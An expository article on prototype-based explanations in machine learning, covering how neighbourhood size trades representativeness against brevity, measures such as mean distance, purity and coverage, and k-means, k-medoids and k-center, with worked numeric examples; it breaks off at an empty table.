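# The tradeoff between faithfulness and interpretability in prototype-based explanations

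## Prototypes, neighbourhoods and the two conflicting demands

A prototype-based explanation describes a dataset, or the behaviour of a machine-learning model, through a small number of representative examples called prototypes, each standing for the points that resemble it. A bank with ten thousand loan applications might describe them by printing five typical ones and noting how many others are like each. People can read this list in a minute, but each prototype represents a large, mixed group of applications and fits many of them badly. A longer list fits the data more closely but takes longer to read, and a list of all ten thousand applications would fit perfectly but explain nothing. Researchers call this the tradeoff between faithfulness and interpretability.

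Researchers have selected a few examples to replace a whole dataset since at least the 1960s, when the usual purpose was an efficient classifier. In *Prototype Selection for Interpretable Classification*, Bien and Tibshirani (2011) instead wanted a short list that would give a specialist a good sense of a dataset too large to look through. Their main example was a US Postal Service collection of 7,291 small images of handwritten digits. Some people write a 7 with a serif and others do not, and a good set of prototypes contains both kinds, so a reader learns about both without going through all 645 sevens.

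Prototypes can explain a dataset without reference to any model, but prototypes that explain a model include the model's outputs. *This part looks alike this* (2025) defines a prototype as an example from the dataset together with the class that the classifier gave it, and requires that there be far fewer prototypes than training examples. A local explanation concerns one prediction. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, paraphrase it as "you were classified like these cases". For example, an applicant whom a model has turned down sees a few earlier applicants whom it also turned down. A global explanation gives a set of prototypes for every class, as an overview of what the model treats as typical. In both cases, the reader assumes that the model handles the points around a prototype much as it handles the prototype.

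Explanations based on examples are less compact than a table of statistics or feature weights. To justify using them, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, appeal to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's theory that people sort things by comparing them with a typical member of a category. Many classifiers instead draw boundaries between categories. Karolczak and Stefanowski concede that the cognitive benefits remain largely unproven in applied, high-stress settings. They also count as prototypes "prototypical parts", or fragments of examples, such as the beak in a photograph of a bird. The basic tradeoff is easiest to see with whole examples.

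### Real and constructed prototypes

A prototype may be a real data point or a constructed one. The standard constructed prototype is the centroid, the average of the points in a group. Its real counterpart is the medoid, the member of the group with the smallest total distance to the other members.

The centroid may not resemble any point in the data. When Bien and Tibshirani put averaged digits next to single original images, the originals were sharper and showed more variety. If each point is an English word, a reader learns very little from a weighted mixture of hundreds of words. A medoid requires only a distance between each pair of points, so it exists even for objects such as protein sequences, which have no natural coordinates to average.

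Constructed prototypes have advantages too. Bien and Tibshirani note that letting prototypes lie anywhere can reduce classification error, especially in data with many dimensions, where no real point may lie near the middle of a group. Karolczak and Stefanowski point out that real examples can also expose private information, as when a hospital publishes a patient's record as a typical case.

*What is Different Between These Datasets?* (Babbar, Guo and Rudin, 2025) lists three sources of prototypes. An expert can pick them by hand, a clustering method such as k-means can supply its cluster centres, or a neural network can learn them during training. All three raise the question of how many prototypes to use.

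### Cells and balls

A prototype's neighbourhood is the set of points it represents. Defining it requires a distance d(x, p) between a point x and a prototype p, and a rule that uses this distance to select the points. Two rules are common, and they behave differently when the number of prototypes changes.

The first rule assigns every point to its nearest prototype. The neighbourhood is then a cell:

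cell of p = all points x for which d(x, p) ≤ d(x, q) for every other prototype q.

Apart from ties, each point in the dataset belongs to exactly one cell, however far it is from that cell's prototype. A cell also depends on the other prototypes, because adding a prototype moves points out of the surrounding cells and into a new one.

The other rule fixes a radius r and takes everything within it. The neighbourhood is then a ball:

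ball of p = all points x for which d(x, p) ≤ r.

A ball does not depend on the other prototypes. Balls can overlap, so that one point has several prototypes, and they can leave gaps, so that some points have none. Coverage is the share of points that lie in at least one ball. Bien and Tibshirani give all balls the same radius and allow some points to remain uncovered, for instance where a ball that reached them would also include points of another class.

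Babbar and colleagues use both rules in the same work. They use cells to count how many points of a dataset belong to each prototype, and balls when choosing which features of a prototype to show. In one test, they set the radius so that each ball held the nearest tenth of the data.

### The two demands

Babbar and colleagues developed their method to explain how two datasets differ, but their account of the tradeoff applies to prototypes generally. Prototype-based explanations rely on each prototype being representative of its neighbourhood. This is usually true when the neighbourhood is small, but as it grows, it includes more varied data, which a single example describes less well. A larger neighbourhood also makes the explanation more general, because one example accounts for more of the data.

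They derive two "conflicting desiderata" from this. Each prototype must represent its neighbourhood faithfully, so the neighbourhood should be small enough. The explanation must also be general, so the neighbourhood should be large enough, which leads to fewer prototypes overall. They compare the problem to choosing the number of clusters in k-means, except that a person can place prototypes to prioritise certain neighbourhoods.

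To plot one demand against the other they need a number for each. They measure the complexity of an explanation, and so its interpretability, by the number of prototypes, k. They measure faithfulness by the average distance from the points to their prototype, where a smaller distance means a more faithful explanation. Faithfulness in this sense is representativeness, the closeness of a prototype to the points it stands for; other authors use the word for agreement with a model's predictions or with its internal computation. With cells, the average over a dataset of n points is

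mean distance = (1/n) × the sum, over all points x, of the distance from x to its nearest prototype.

Both numbers are proxies. The number of prototypes measures how much there is to read, but not whether anyone understands it. The mean distance is only as meaningful as the distance measure used to compute it.

### Nine points on a line

The nine numbers 1, 2, 3, 11, 12, 13, 31, 32 and 33 illustrate the conflict, with the absolute difference between two numbers as the distance. Prototypes must be chosen from the list, and each point belongs to the cell of its nearest prototype. For each k, the best k prototypes are those that minimise the mean distance from each point to its nearest prototype.

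| k | Best prototypes | Points per prototype, on average | Mean distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 9 | 10.22 | 21 |
| 2 | 3 and 32, or 11 and 32 | 4.5 | 3.56 | 10 |
| 3 | 2, 12 and 32 | 3 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 4 | 2, 12 and 32 with one of them replaced by two points from its group | 2.25 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 9 | all nine points | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With one prototype, the best choice is 12, the medoid of the whole set. Its distances to the nine points are 11, 10, 9, 1, 0, 1, 19, 20 and 21, with a mean of 10.22. A reader who sees only the number 12 would expect values around 12 and would be right about three of the nine points. The centroid, 15.33, lies in the gap between 13 and 31 and has a larger mean distance of 11.11.

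A second prototype brings the mean distance down by almost two thirds. It shows the reader that there is a group of high values around 32, and it describes that group well. The other six points share one prototype, and 3 and 11 are tied as the best choice. A prototype at 3 fits 1, 2 and 3 closely but lies 8, 9 and 10 away from the rest. With 11, the low numbers fit badly instead. The two explanations have the same score, but the first gives the reader no sign of the values around 12, and the second gives no sign of those around 2. This is not visible in the mean of 3.56, which combines a cell with a mean distance of 0.67 and a cell with a mean distance of 5. *Prototype-based Dataset Comparison* (2023) makes the general point that a set of prototypes only approximates what a dataset contains, so a missing prototype does not show that the data have nothing of that kind.

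The constructed point 7, the centroid of the lower six numbers, ties with 3 and 11 on mean distance and reduces the largest distance from 10 to 6. On both measures it is at least as good a prototype as the real points. But the closest value in the data is 4 away, so 7 would mislead a reader who took it for a typical case.

At k = 3, each group has its own prototype and no point is more than 1 away from it. The reader sees that the values gather around 2, 12 and 32, and that the second gap is twice the first. The three numbers don't show how spread out each group is, or how many points it contains unless a count appears beside each prototype.

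The fourth prototype only splits one of the three groups, lowering the mean distance by 0.11, compared with 2.89 for the third. Nine splits are equally good, and a reader shown one of the resulting sets, such as 1, 3, 12 and 32, could take it as evidence of four groups. Each further prototype lowers the mean by another 0.11, until at k = 9 the distance is zero and the prototypes are simply the original data. Three is clearly a good number here because the points fall into three tight groups with wide gaps between them. Without such gaps, there would be no obvious number of prototypes to choose.

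Increasing k by one can also remove prototypes that were in the previous best set. The point 12 is the best single prototype, but it is not in the best pair, and it is in the best set again at k = 3. Keeping 12 and adding 32 would give a mean distance of 3.78, slightly worse than the best pair. A reader who asks for a little more detail may therefore get a list that omits prototypes they have already seen.

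The neighbourhoods so far are all cells, so the choice of k determines their average size. With nine points and k prototypes, each cell contains 9/k points on average. The best prototypes then determine the individual cells, with no set limit on how far a cell may reach.

Balls also require a choice of radius. With a radius of 1, the prototypes 2, 12 and 32 cover all nine points. If only two prototypes are allowed, 2 and 12 cover six points, and the mean distance from those six to their prototypes is 0.67, the same as in the three-prototype solution. However, 31, 32 and 33 then belong to no prototype, so coverage falls to 67 per cent. Under the cell rule, with the same two prototypes, those three points would join the cell of 12, at distances of 19, 20 and 21, and the mean distance for the whole set would rise to 7.11.

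A larger radius restores full coverage with fewer prototypes, but they fit the data less closely. At a radius of 10, 3 and 32 together cover every point. At a radius of 20, a single prototype is enough, but it has to be 13 rather than 12, which is 21 away from 33.

Balls therefore allow an explanation to be both short and close-fitting, but only if it leaves out part of the data. A low mean distance for the covered points means little unless the reader also knows the coverage. One remedy that Vidal and Ferry describe is to print "criticisms" next to the prototypes. Criticisms are data points chosen because the prototypes represent them poorly. In the two-prototype example with radius 1, the number 32 would be a natural criticism. Including it would alert the reader to the high values but add a third item to the list.

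## Measuring faithfulness, and why it falls as neighbourhoods grow

Researchers use the word "faithfulness" for three different properties. The mean distance from points to their prototypes measures one of them, and the other two concern the model that makes the predictions. A set of prototypes can do well on one property and badly on another.

### Three senses of faithfulness

The mean distance measures representativeness. It requires only the data and a distance function, so this sense of faithfulness applies even when there is no model to explain.

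Fidelity is agreement with a model's predictions. A simple way to measure it is to assign each point the model's prediction for its nearest prototype, then count how often this matches the model's prediction for the point itself. *From Confusion to Clarity* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) includes such a count among nine scores for comparing prototype methods.

Suppose a bank's model rejects applicants who earn less than 30,000 dollars and approves the rest. One prototype at 10,000 (rejected) and another at 50,000 (approved) reproduce its decisions with perfect fidelity, because 30,000 is halfway between them. Yet an applicant who earns 200,000 is 150,000 away from the nearest prototype. Now suppose half of the applicants earn 29,000 and the other half 31,000. A single prototype at 29,000 is within 2,000 dollars of everyone but gives the wrong decision for half of them.

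Monke and colleagues found a similar split in real heartbeat recordings. They grouped the recordings into clusters and counted a cluster as represented if some prototype was nearer to its centroid than the cluster's points were on average. For three of the five networks they trained with one method, fidelity was 1.00 but no clusters were represented. The prototypes led to the right prediction every time without being typical of any group of heartbeats. A second method had lower fidelity, between 0.69 and 0.88, but its prototypes represented 57 to 80 per cent of the clusters. Every network had four prototypes, so the number of prototypes does not explain the difference.

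The third sense is faithfulness to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction. Low fidelity counts against faithfulness in this sense, because an explanation that leads to different decisions from the model's cannot correctly describe how the model decides. Inferring faithfulness from high fidelity requires assuming that models that make the same predictions also reason in the same way. The bank example shows why this assumption is doubtful. If income and postcode are correlated closely enough, a model that uses only postcode could make the same decisions as one that uses only income, and the same two prototypes would fit both.

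Jacovi and Goldberg identify another assumption in the literature, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, a method that explains two such cases differently is unfaithful. Any method that uses cells can fail this test at the borders between cells, where two almost identical applicants, both approved, can see different prototypes. Jacovi and Goldberg don't think such failures make a method useless. Every explanation is an approximation, so strict tests will eventually reject every method. They propose degrees of faithfulness instead, so that an explanation might be faithful enough in some neighbourhoods but not in others.

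No distance between data points can settle how a model computes its output. The measures below therefore concern representativeness and fidelity.

### Distance, purity and coverage

Let D(x) be the distance from a point x to its nearest prototype. The mean distance is then the average of D(x), and coverage at a radius r is the share of points for which D(x) ≤ r. Two other measures are common:

largest distance = the greatest D(x) of any point

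purity = the share of points that have the same label as their nearest prototype.

As with the nine numbers, the mean distance can hide a group that the prototypes represent badly, especially a small one. If one per cent of the points are 50 units from their prototype, they add only 0.5 to the mean.

The largest distance, also called the covering radius, gives a guarantee for every point, but a single unusual point can determine it. Take the nine numbers from the earlier example (1, 2, 3, 11, 12, 13, 31, 32 and 33) and add a tenth, 50. The three prototypes 2, 12 and 32 give the lowest possible mean distance, 2.4, but their largest distance is 18 because of the 50. The largest distance can be reduced to 10 at best, and only by making 50 a prototype. The other two prototypes then have to represent the remaining nine points, so the groups around 2 and 12 share one again and are represented less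 well.

The meaning of purity depends on where the labels come from. If they are the model's predictions, purity is the same as fidelity in the simple test above. If they come from the data, purity measures how well the prototypes would work as a classifier. Purity does not measure variety within a class in either case, so a set of prototypes for handwritten digits could have high purity without including a 7 with a serif. Purity can also be high just because one class is common. If a bank approves 95 per cent of applicants, an approved applicant used as the only prototype has a purity of 95 per cent.

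Coverage depends on the radius chosen as the threshold. The prototypes 3 and 32 cover 56 per cent of the original nine numbers at a radius of 1, 67 per cent at any radius from 2 to just under 8, and all of them at 10. Coverage also does not distinguish a point just outside the radius from one far away. Babbar and colleagues avoid relying on one threshold by computing the area under a curve of coverage at many thresholds. There is no agreed standard, and Karolczak and Stefanowski describe formal measures of how well prototypes cover the data as still at an early stage.

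### What must get worse, and what need not

Part of the tradeoff follows from arithmetic, because widening the ball around a fixed prototype never lowers the mean distance to it. Points already inside a ball of radius r are at most r from the prototype, so their mean distance is at most r. Any point the wider ball adds is more than r away, so it raises the mean. With 12 as the prototype for the nine numbers, the mean distance is 0.67 at a radius of 1, 5.33 at a radius of 11 and 10.22 at a radius of 21.

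A typical point's distance from the prototype also depends on the number of dimensions. If points are spread evenly through a D-dimensional ball of radius r centred on the prototype, their mean distance from it is r × D/(D + 1). This is half the radius in one dimension, but 91 per cent of it in ten. Nearly all the points are then close to the edge, and very few are close to the prototype.

Similarly, with cells, adding a prototype never raises the overall mean distance. Each point either stays with its old prototype or moves to the new one because it is closer, so no D(x) increases. For the same reason, the largest distance cannot rise and coverage at a given radius cannot fall. *Enhancing Treatment Effect Estimation via Active Learning* (2025) uses the result about the largest distance to analyse how an estimate improves as more examples receive labels.

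The improvement can be slow. For data spread evenly over D dimensions, halving the distances takes roughly 2 to the power D times as many prototypes, or about a thousand times as many in ten dimensions. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) describes an image classifier that shows people the stored images most similar to the one it is classifying. Increasing the number of stored prototypes from 200 to 5,000 reduced the visual difference between the classified images and the examples shown, on a standard measure, from 5.75 to 5.34, or about 7 per cent. The classifier's accuracy stayed between 96.63 and 96.69 per cent, so someone who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed that the examples had become more similar to the classified images.

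The result for cells holds for the dataset as a whole but not for each prototype. For example, a prototype at 0 might represent three points, at −5, 1 and 1, whose mean distance from it is 2.33. If one of the points at 1 becomes a second prototype, both points there move to its cell, and only the point at −5 remains in the cell of 0. The mean distance in the cell of 0 rises to 5, while the mean for all three points falls to 1.67. The prototype at 0 now has a smaller neighbourhood but represents it less well.

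Purity can rise or fall. Suppose a model approves points 0, 6 and 7 and rejects point 5, and prototypes are added to the list in the order shown.

| Prototypes | Mean distance | Largest distance | Coverage at radius 1 | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 7 | 25% | 75% |
| 0 and 5 | 0.75 | 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 0, 5 and 6 | 0.25 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The prototype at 5 improves every measure of distance and coverage, but it is the only rejected point in an approved region, so points 6 and 7 now have a rejected applicant as their nearest example. A third prototype corrects this. Someone who tracks only purity might stop at one prototype and conclude that adding more makes the explanation worse.

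A stricter kind of purity does always move in one direction. Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens*, call a ball pure only if every point in it has the same label as its centre. They define the purity of a radius as the probability that the ball around a randomly drawn point is pure. A wider ball contains everything that was in the narrower one, so it can lose its purity but never regain it. Coverage, meanwhile, rises with the radius. They combine the two in a limit on the error of the rule that gives each point the label of its nearest prototype:

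error ≤ (1 − coverage) + (1 − strict purity).

The proof treats every point outside the balls as an error, which gives the first term. A point inside a ball has its nearest prototype within the radius. If the rule mislabels the point, that prototype has a different label from the point, so the ball around the point is not pure. Errors inside the balls are therefore no more common than impure balls.

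The formula applies to any labels, and when the labels are a model's predictions, it limits the loss of fidelity. For a given number of prototypes, a small radius makes the first term large, and a large radius makes the second term large. Yehuda and colleagues note that when prototypes are few, full coverage requires such wide balls that the limit can reach 1, at which point it rules nothing out. Their method therefore accepts partial coverage at a fixed radius, though *Generalized Coverage for More Robust Low-Budget Active Learning* (2024) adds that its performance is sensitive to the choice of radius.

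### From distance to predictions

Closeness to a prototype guarantees a similar prediction only if the model's output changes gradually. Let f(x) be the model's score for the point x, and suppose that the score changes by at most L per unit of distance. For any point x and prototype p, the ratio of |f(x) − f(p)| to d(x, p) is then at most L, and multiplying by the distance gives

|f(x) − f(p)| ≤ L × d(x, p).

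Suppose the model approves applicants with scores of at least 0.5, L is 0.2, and the prototype has a score of 0.9. Within a distance of 2, an applicant's score can be at most 0.4 lower than the prototype's, so it is at least 0.5 and the model approves everyone. At a distance of 3, the score can be up to 0.6 lower. In that worst case it is 0.3, and the model rejects an applicant whom the explanation compares to an approved one.

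The safe distance is the gap between the prototype's score and the threshold, divided by L. A prototype with a score of 0.6 is safe only up to a distance of 0.5, a quarter of the distance for the prototype with a score of 0.9. The same radius can therefore be safe around one prototype and too large around another. Averaging the formula over all points shows that the mean difference in scores is at most L times the mean distance, which is the most direct link between representativeness and fidelity.

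This link is useful only if L is small enough. Equilbey (2026), in *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?*, examined guarantees of this type for core-set selection, which chooses the examples people should label before a model learns from them. This closely resembles choosing prototypes, because each chosen example stands for the unlabelled ones nearest to it. One of the datasets contained 2,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. The study focused on the model's loss, a measure of error that here runs from 0 to 1.

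Over 50 selections of 148 images each, using distances between raw pixels, the average loss on all the images differed from the loss on the selected images, weighted by cell size, by a mean of 0.32. The guarantee allowed a mean difference of up to 3.97. Since no difference can exceed 1, the guarantee was correct but uninformative. For seven of the eight distances that Equilbey tried, the product of distance and rate of change in the formula was greater than 1 by itself.

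Distances alone can guarantee perfect purity, but this requires far too many prototypes. Let Δ be the distance between the two closest images that show different digits. If the largest distance from any image to its nearest prototype is below Δ, every image's nearest prototype must show the same digit as the image. On the MNIST images, Equilbey found that a standard method for reducing this largest distance had to select 89.5 per cent of the dataset to bring it below Δ, and he proved that no method could do so with less than 18.7 per cent. On a second set of 1,297 smaller digit images, the standard method needed 53.9 per cent. A few ambiguous digits are enough to make Δ very small. A readable explanation will therefore usually lack this guarantee, so its fidelity has to be measured.

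### Different measures favour different prototypes

Equilbey also compared three ways of selecting the images. All started from the same 20 images and added as many as 128 more. Greedy k-center adds the image farthest from those already selected, which keeps the largest distance low. Greedy k-medoids adds the image that most reduces the mean distance. The third method picks images at random. Equilbey ran each comparison 50 times.

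As intended, k-center had the smallest maximum distance, while k-medoids had the smallest mean distance and, on both sets of digits, the highest purity. On MNIST, k-center had an even larger mean distance than random selection because it had chosen isolated images and left most of the data farther from any selected image, much as the number 50 took up a prototype in the example above. With all 128 images added, k-center had a smaller maximum distance than random selection but a larger mean distance in all 50 runs, whichever of the eight distances was used.

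For prototypes, this is a reason to prefer the mean distance to the largest distance when there are no labels for measuring purity. The evidence is limited, though, because both image sets consist of handwritten digits, which form fairly distinct classes. On Equilbey's third dataset, an artificial one with two overlapping classes, the three methods hardly differed in purity. Where similar points often have different labels, moving prototypes closer to the data may not improve fidelity much.

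### Earlier experiments with the radius

The effect of widening a neighbourhood was already known from local surrogates, which are simple models that imitate a complex model around a single point. Researchers fit a surrogate by sampling other points from a ball around that point and training the simple model on the complex model's predictions for them. A prototype is an even simpler surrogate because it predicts the same output throughout its neighbourhood.

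Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, varied the radius of the ball. In their main experiment, a neural network had learned to separate two interlocking crescents of points, and the surrogate could only separate the classes with a straight line. At each radius they fitted 500 surrogates to different random samples of 200 points. As the radius grew, the surrogates generally agreed less with the network, and they began to differ slightly more from one another.

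The content of the explanation changed as well. One of the two features had a negative coefficient in small balls and a positive one in large balls. Someone who read the local explanation would conclude that raising this feature made a class less likely, while a reader of the broader explanation of the same prediction would conclude the opposite. A straight line that fits a short stretch of a curved boundary can slope the opposite way from the line that best fits the whole boundary.

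A simpler surrogate was often enough in a smaller region. Decision trees with no size limit fit well at every radius and became smaller as the ball shrank. The paper treats fidelity, complexity and the size of the region as three quantities to balance, and prefers the larger region when the other two are equal. Most of these experiments used artificial data in two dimensions, which makes the curves easy to see but gives little evidence of how quickly agreement falls in real datasets. The decline was also only a general trend, unlike the result for mean distance, which follows from arithmetic. As with purity, a wider ball can happen to include points on which the simple explanation is right.

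### The choice of distance

All of these measures depend on the distance, so even a change of units can alter them. Suppose one prototype is a 60-year-old who earns 30,000 dollars and another is a 25-year-old who earns 31,000. An applicant aged 26 earns 30,400. With income in dollars and age in years, the straight-line distance is about 401 to the older person and 600 to the younger, so the applicant's representative is someone 34 years older. With income in thousands of dollars, the distances are about 34 and 1.2, so the representative is the 25-year-old.

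Rescaling all the features together does less harm, but it still affects some scores. If every distance doubles, the mean and largest distances double too, L halves, and purity and the limit on the change in score stay the same. Monke and colleagues convert the mean distance into a score between 0 and 1 by raising e to the power of minus the mean distance. One of their networks scored 0.43, but it would have scored 0.66 with the same prototypes and predictions if all the distances inside the network had been half as large. Equilbey avoids this by dividing distances by Δ before comparing them.

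Distance is also hard to define for tables of data, which often mix quantities such as income with categories such as occupation. It is unclear what difference in income should count as much as a change of occupation. Karolczak and Stefanowski warn that distances also concentrate when there are many columns, meaning that the nearest and farthest points are almost equally far away, so calling one prototype the nearest means little. They add that standard distances do not capture whether a model treats two cases alike. They propose measuring distance between learned representations, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes for each input on the way to its prediction.

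Distances in raw features and in a learned representation can disagree. Moving a handwritten 7 a few pixels to the left changes many of its pixels, so the shifted image is far from the original in raw pixels, but a network that recognises digits wherever they appear may compute nearly the same representation for both. Training may also bring a 7 with a serif and one without close together in the representation if the difference does not help the network name the digit, even though a person would see two different shapes.

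The choice of distance can greatly affect purity. In Equilbey's experiments on MNIST, the share of images whose nearest selected example showed a different digit ranged from 17 to 40 per cent across distances. Each figure is an average over 50 selections of 148 images, which k-center made using that distance. Raw pixels gave 30 per cent. The benefit of a learned distance depended on its training. A representation that a network had learned from 20,000 other labelled images gave the best result, 17 per cent, but one learned from only 100 gave 29 per cent, hardly better than pixels.

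Measuring distance in the model's internal representation makes nearby points more likely to receive similar predictions, which helps fidelity. It also makes representativeness harder for readers to check, because they see the original examples and not the representation. Babbar and colleagues found this with pictures of household and office objects. Some of a prototype's nearest neighbours showed quite different objects drawn in the same art style, and the viewer had to guess what the group had in common. They advise users to look at a prototype's neighbours as well as the prototype before acting on an explanation.

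## The comparison with k-means: choosing cluster centres and their number

K-means is the most widely taught method of clustering, which divides data into groups of similar points. It represents each of k groups by a centre, the average of the group's points, so its output resembles a prototype-based explanation. Babbar and colleagues compare choosing how many prototypes to show with choosing k. Statisticians have debated how to choose k since at least 1953, and much of what they have learned applies to prototypes, although a k that suits the data may not suit the person reading the explanation.

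### Three ways to place the centres

Stuart Lloyd worked out the standard k-means algorithm at Bell Labs in 1957 as a way to transmit signals using a limited set of values. Rounding a signal to the nearest allowed value introduces an error, and the aim is to choose values that keep the total error small. K-means minimises

squared error = the sum, over all points x, of the squared distance from x to its nearest centre.

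The centres can lie anywhere. For one group, the best centre is the average. For several groups, the problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves it quickly for every dataset. The standard algorithm therefore starts with a guess and improves it:

1. Choose k starting centres.
2. Assign each point to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of its points.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no point changes centre.

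Neither step can increase the squared error, and there are only finitely many ways to divide the points, so the algorithm always stops. The earlier example used the nine numbers 1, 2, 3, 11, 12, 13, 31, 32 and 33. With k = 2 and the poor starting centres 1 and 2, every number except 1 is at first nearest to 2, so the second centre moves to 17.125, the average of those eight. The centres then move to 2 and 22, and after two more rounds they settle at 7 and 32, with a squared error of 156.

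The algorithm can also stop at a bad solution. With k = 3 and starting centres of 12, 31 and 33, it can end at 7, 31.5 and 33, with a squared error of 154.5, while the centres 2, 12 and 32 have an error of 6. A reader given the worse list would see two nearly identical high values and no sign that the low values form two groups. Running the algorithm from several starting points can help, and so can k-means++, which *Learning Manifolds with K-Means and K-Flats* (2012) describes. k-means++ picks the starting centres from the data one at a time. After the first pick, each point's chance of being chosen is proportional to its squared distance from the nearest centre already chosen. If the first pick is 12, the second comes from a different group more than 99 per cent of the time.

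K-medoids minimises the total distance instead of the total squared distance, and every centre must be a real data point. It is also NP-hard. The usual method is Partitioning Around Medoids (PAM). As *Consistency of Optimal Matching-based Clustering for Mixtures of Markov Chains* (2026) explains, PAM builds a starting set greedily, then swaps medoids for other points as long as a swap lowers the total. On the nine numbers with k = 2, PAM begins with 12 and adds 32, for a total distance of 34. Swapping 12 for 3 lowers the total to 32, and no further swap helps.

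The main drawback of k-medoids has been its long running time on large datasets, which newer algorithms reduce. *BanditPAM++* (2023) reports the same results as an earlier fast method on a collection of small photographs, in less than a tenth of the time.

K-center minimises the largest distance from any point to its nearest centre. The greedy method that Equilbey tested, also called farthest-point selection, approximates this by repeatedly adding the point farthest from those already chosen. From any starting point, its largest distance is at most twice the best possible. To see why, suppose that after k choices some point is a distance D from the nearest chosen one. That point and the k chosen points are all at least D apart. For any set of k centres, two of these k + 1 points must share a nearest centre, and that centre must be at least D/2 from one of them.

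Starting from 1, farthest-point selection adds 33 and then 13. The largest distance from any number to its nearest centre is then 2, twice the best possible value of 1. The method finds all three groups but represents each by a point at its edge instead of the one in its middle (2, 12 or 32).

The table compares the optimal solutions for the nine numbers, and for the same numbers with 50 added.

| | K-means | K-medoids | K-center, with real points |
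|---|---|---|---|
| Minimises | Total squared distance | Total distance | Largest distance |
| Nine numbers, k = 2 | 7 and 32 | 3 or 11, and 32 | 3 or 11, and any of 31, 32 and 33 |
| With 50 added, k = 3 | 7, 32 and 50 | 2, 12 and 32 | 3 or 11, any of 31, 32 and 33, and 50 |

K-center has several equally good answers because only the worst-represented point counts. One isolated value can also change the k-means solution, as the last row shows. Putting 50 in a group with 31, 32 and 33 raises the squared error by 243, while merging the two low groups raises it by only 150, so k-means merges them and gives 50 its own centre. K-medoids uses unsquared distances. Leaving 50 in the high group adds 18 to the total distance and merging the low groups adds 26, so k-medoids keeps all three groups. K-medoids is the safer choice for explaining common cases, but a reader looking for unusual cases may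 prefer k-means or k-center.

### An average shown as an example

At k = 2, the k-means centre 7 and the medoid 3 each have a total distance of 30 to the six lower numbers, but the squared error is 154 for 7 and 250 for 3. The squared error is higher for 3 because squaring gives large distances more weight, and the farthest of these numbers is 10 away from 3.

However, 7 is misleading as an example because the nearest real values are 4 away. The problem is more obvious with several features. If half the applicants in a group are 22-year-olds who rent and half are 68-year-olds who own their homes, the average applicant is 45 and owns half a home. *BanditPAM* (2020) argues for medoids on the grounds that a k-means centre is generally not a point in the dataset and may not be interpretable. Labelling 7 as an average prevents the reader from mistaking it for a real case, but doesn't reveal that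 the group has two parts.

Using a real point instead has an exact cost. For a group of m points,

squared error around a point p = squared error around the average + m × (distance from p to the average)².

For the prototype 3 this is 154 + 6 × 4² = 250. The formula shows that the best real substitute for the average, on this measure, is the data point nearest to it. At k = 3 the averages are 2, 12 and 32, which are all real values, so using real prototypes does not increase the error. A large distance between the average and the nearest real point can be a sign that a cluster combines separate groups, but in data with many dimensions even a single group may have no points near its middle.

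### How quickly the error falls

Halving the distances in ten-dimensional data takes about a thousand times as many prototypes, as noted earlier. The general result behind this figure is Zador's theorem, whose history Boutoille and Pagès (2026), in *Zador Theorem for optimal quantization with respect to Bregman divergences*, summarise. Zador studied the problem in a doctoral thesis in the 1960s, mainly for evenly spread data, and Graf and Luschgy gave the first complete proof of the general version in 2000. For data spread over d dimensions, the lowest possible mean squared distance with k centres is approximately

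C × k^(−2/d)

when k is large. The constant C depends on how the data are distributed. Taking the square root, the typical distance shrinks like k^(−1/d).

A square map divided into equal smaller squares, each with a prototype in the middle, shows why. Halving every distance to the prototypes means halving the side of each small square, so the map needs four times as many squares. A cube needs eight times as many, and a d-dimensional space needs 2^d times as many. More generally, as *Asymptotic quantization on Riemannian manifolds via covering growth estimates* (2024) notes, reducing the error by a factor of r takes r^d times as many points.

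A better arrangement of the centres reduces the mean squared distance by a constant factor but does not change the rate at which it falls as centres are added. In two dimensions the best cells are regular hexagons, which reduce the mean squared distance by only 4 per cent compared with squares.

| Dimensions | Increase in k that halves the typical distance | Reduction in distance from doubling k |
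|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 50% |
| 2 | 4 times | 29% |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 7% |
| 13 | 8,192 times | 5% |
| 21 | about 2.1 million times | 3% |

The relevant number of dimensions is usually much smaller than the number of columns or pixels. A thousand photographs of a cup on a turntable may have a million pixels each, but they differ only in the angle of the cup. The images therefore lie along a curve, so their intrinsic dimension is 1.

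Perera, Alves dos Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Gap*, used the theorem to estimate the intrinsic dimension d of real datasets. They chose random sets of n points, measured the average squared distance from the data to the nearest chosen point, and repeated this for several values of n. When the logarithm of this average is plotted against the logarithm of n, the slope should be −2/d, so they could calculate d from the measured slope. The estimate was 13 for the MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels, 18 for the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and 21 for the more varied photographs of Tiny ImageNet.

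These estimates are uncertain. Earlier work that Perera and colleagues cite put MNIST between 7 and 13 dimensions. Halving the distance would then take between 128 and 8,192 times as many prototypes. Even the lower figure would turn a list of ten digits into one of 1,280. For image data like these, adding a few prototypes to an explanation can improve its fit only slightly, unless the data also fall into distinct groups.

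The theorem describes the error when k is large, but an explanation usually has few prototypes. When k is small, the error can fall much faster if new prototypes separate distinct groups. For data spread evenly along a line, the squared error at k = 2 is about a quarter of its value at k = 1, and at k = 3 it is about a ninth. For the nine numbers, it falls from 1,406 to 156 and then to 6, which is less than half a per cent of its value at k = 1. After that, new prototypes only split groups that are already tight. The methods below look for this change from fast to slow improvement.

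### The elbow, the silhouette and the gap

The elbow method plots the squared error against k and picks the point where the curve bends and starts to flatten. The silhouette compares how close each point is to its own cluster and to the nearest other one. If a is a point's average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster, then

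silhouette of the point = (b − a) / the larger of a and b.

A value near 1 means that the point is much closer to its own cluster than to any other, and a point alone in its cluster gets 0. The method picks the k with the highest average silhouette. The table gives both measures for the nine numbers, together with two others discussed below.

| k | Squared error | Average silhouette | Elbow statistic | Variance ratio |
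|---|---|---|---|---|
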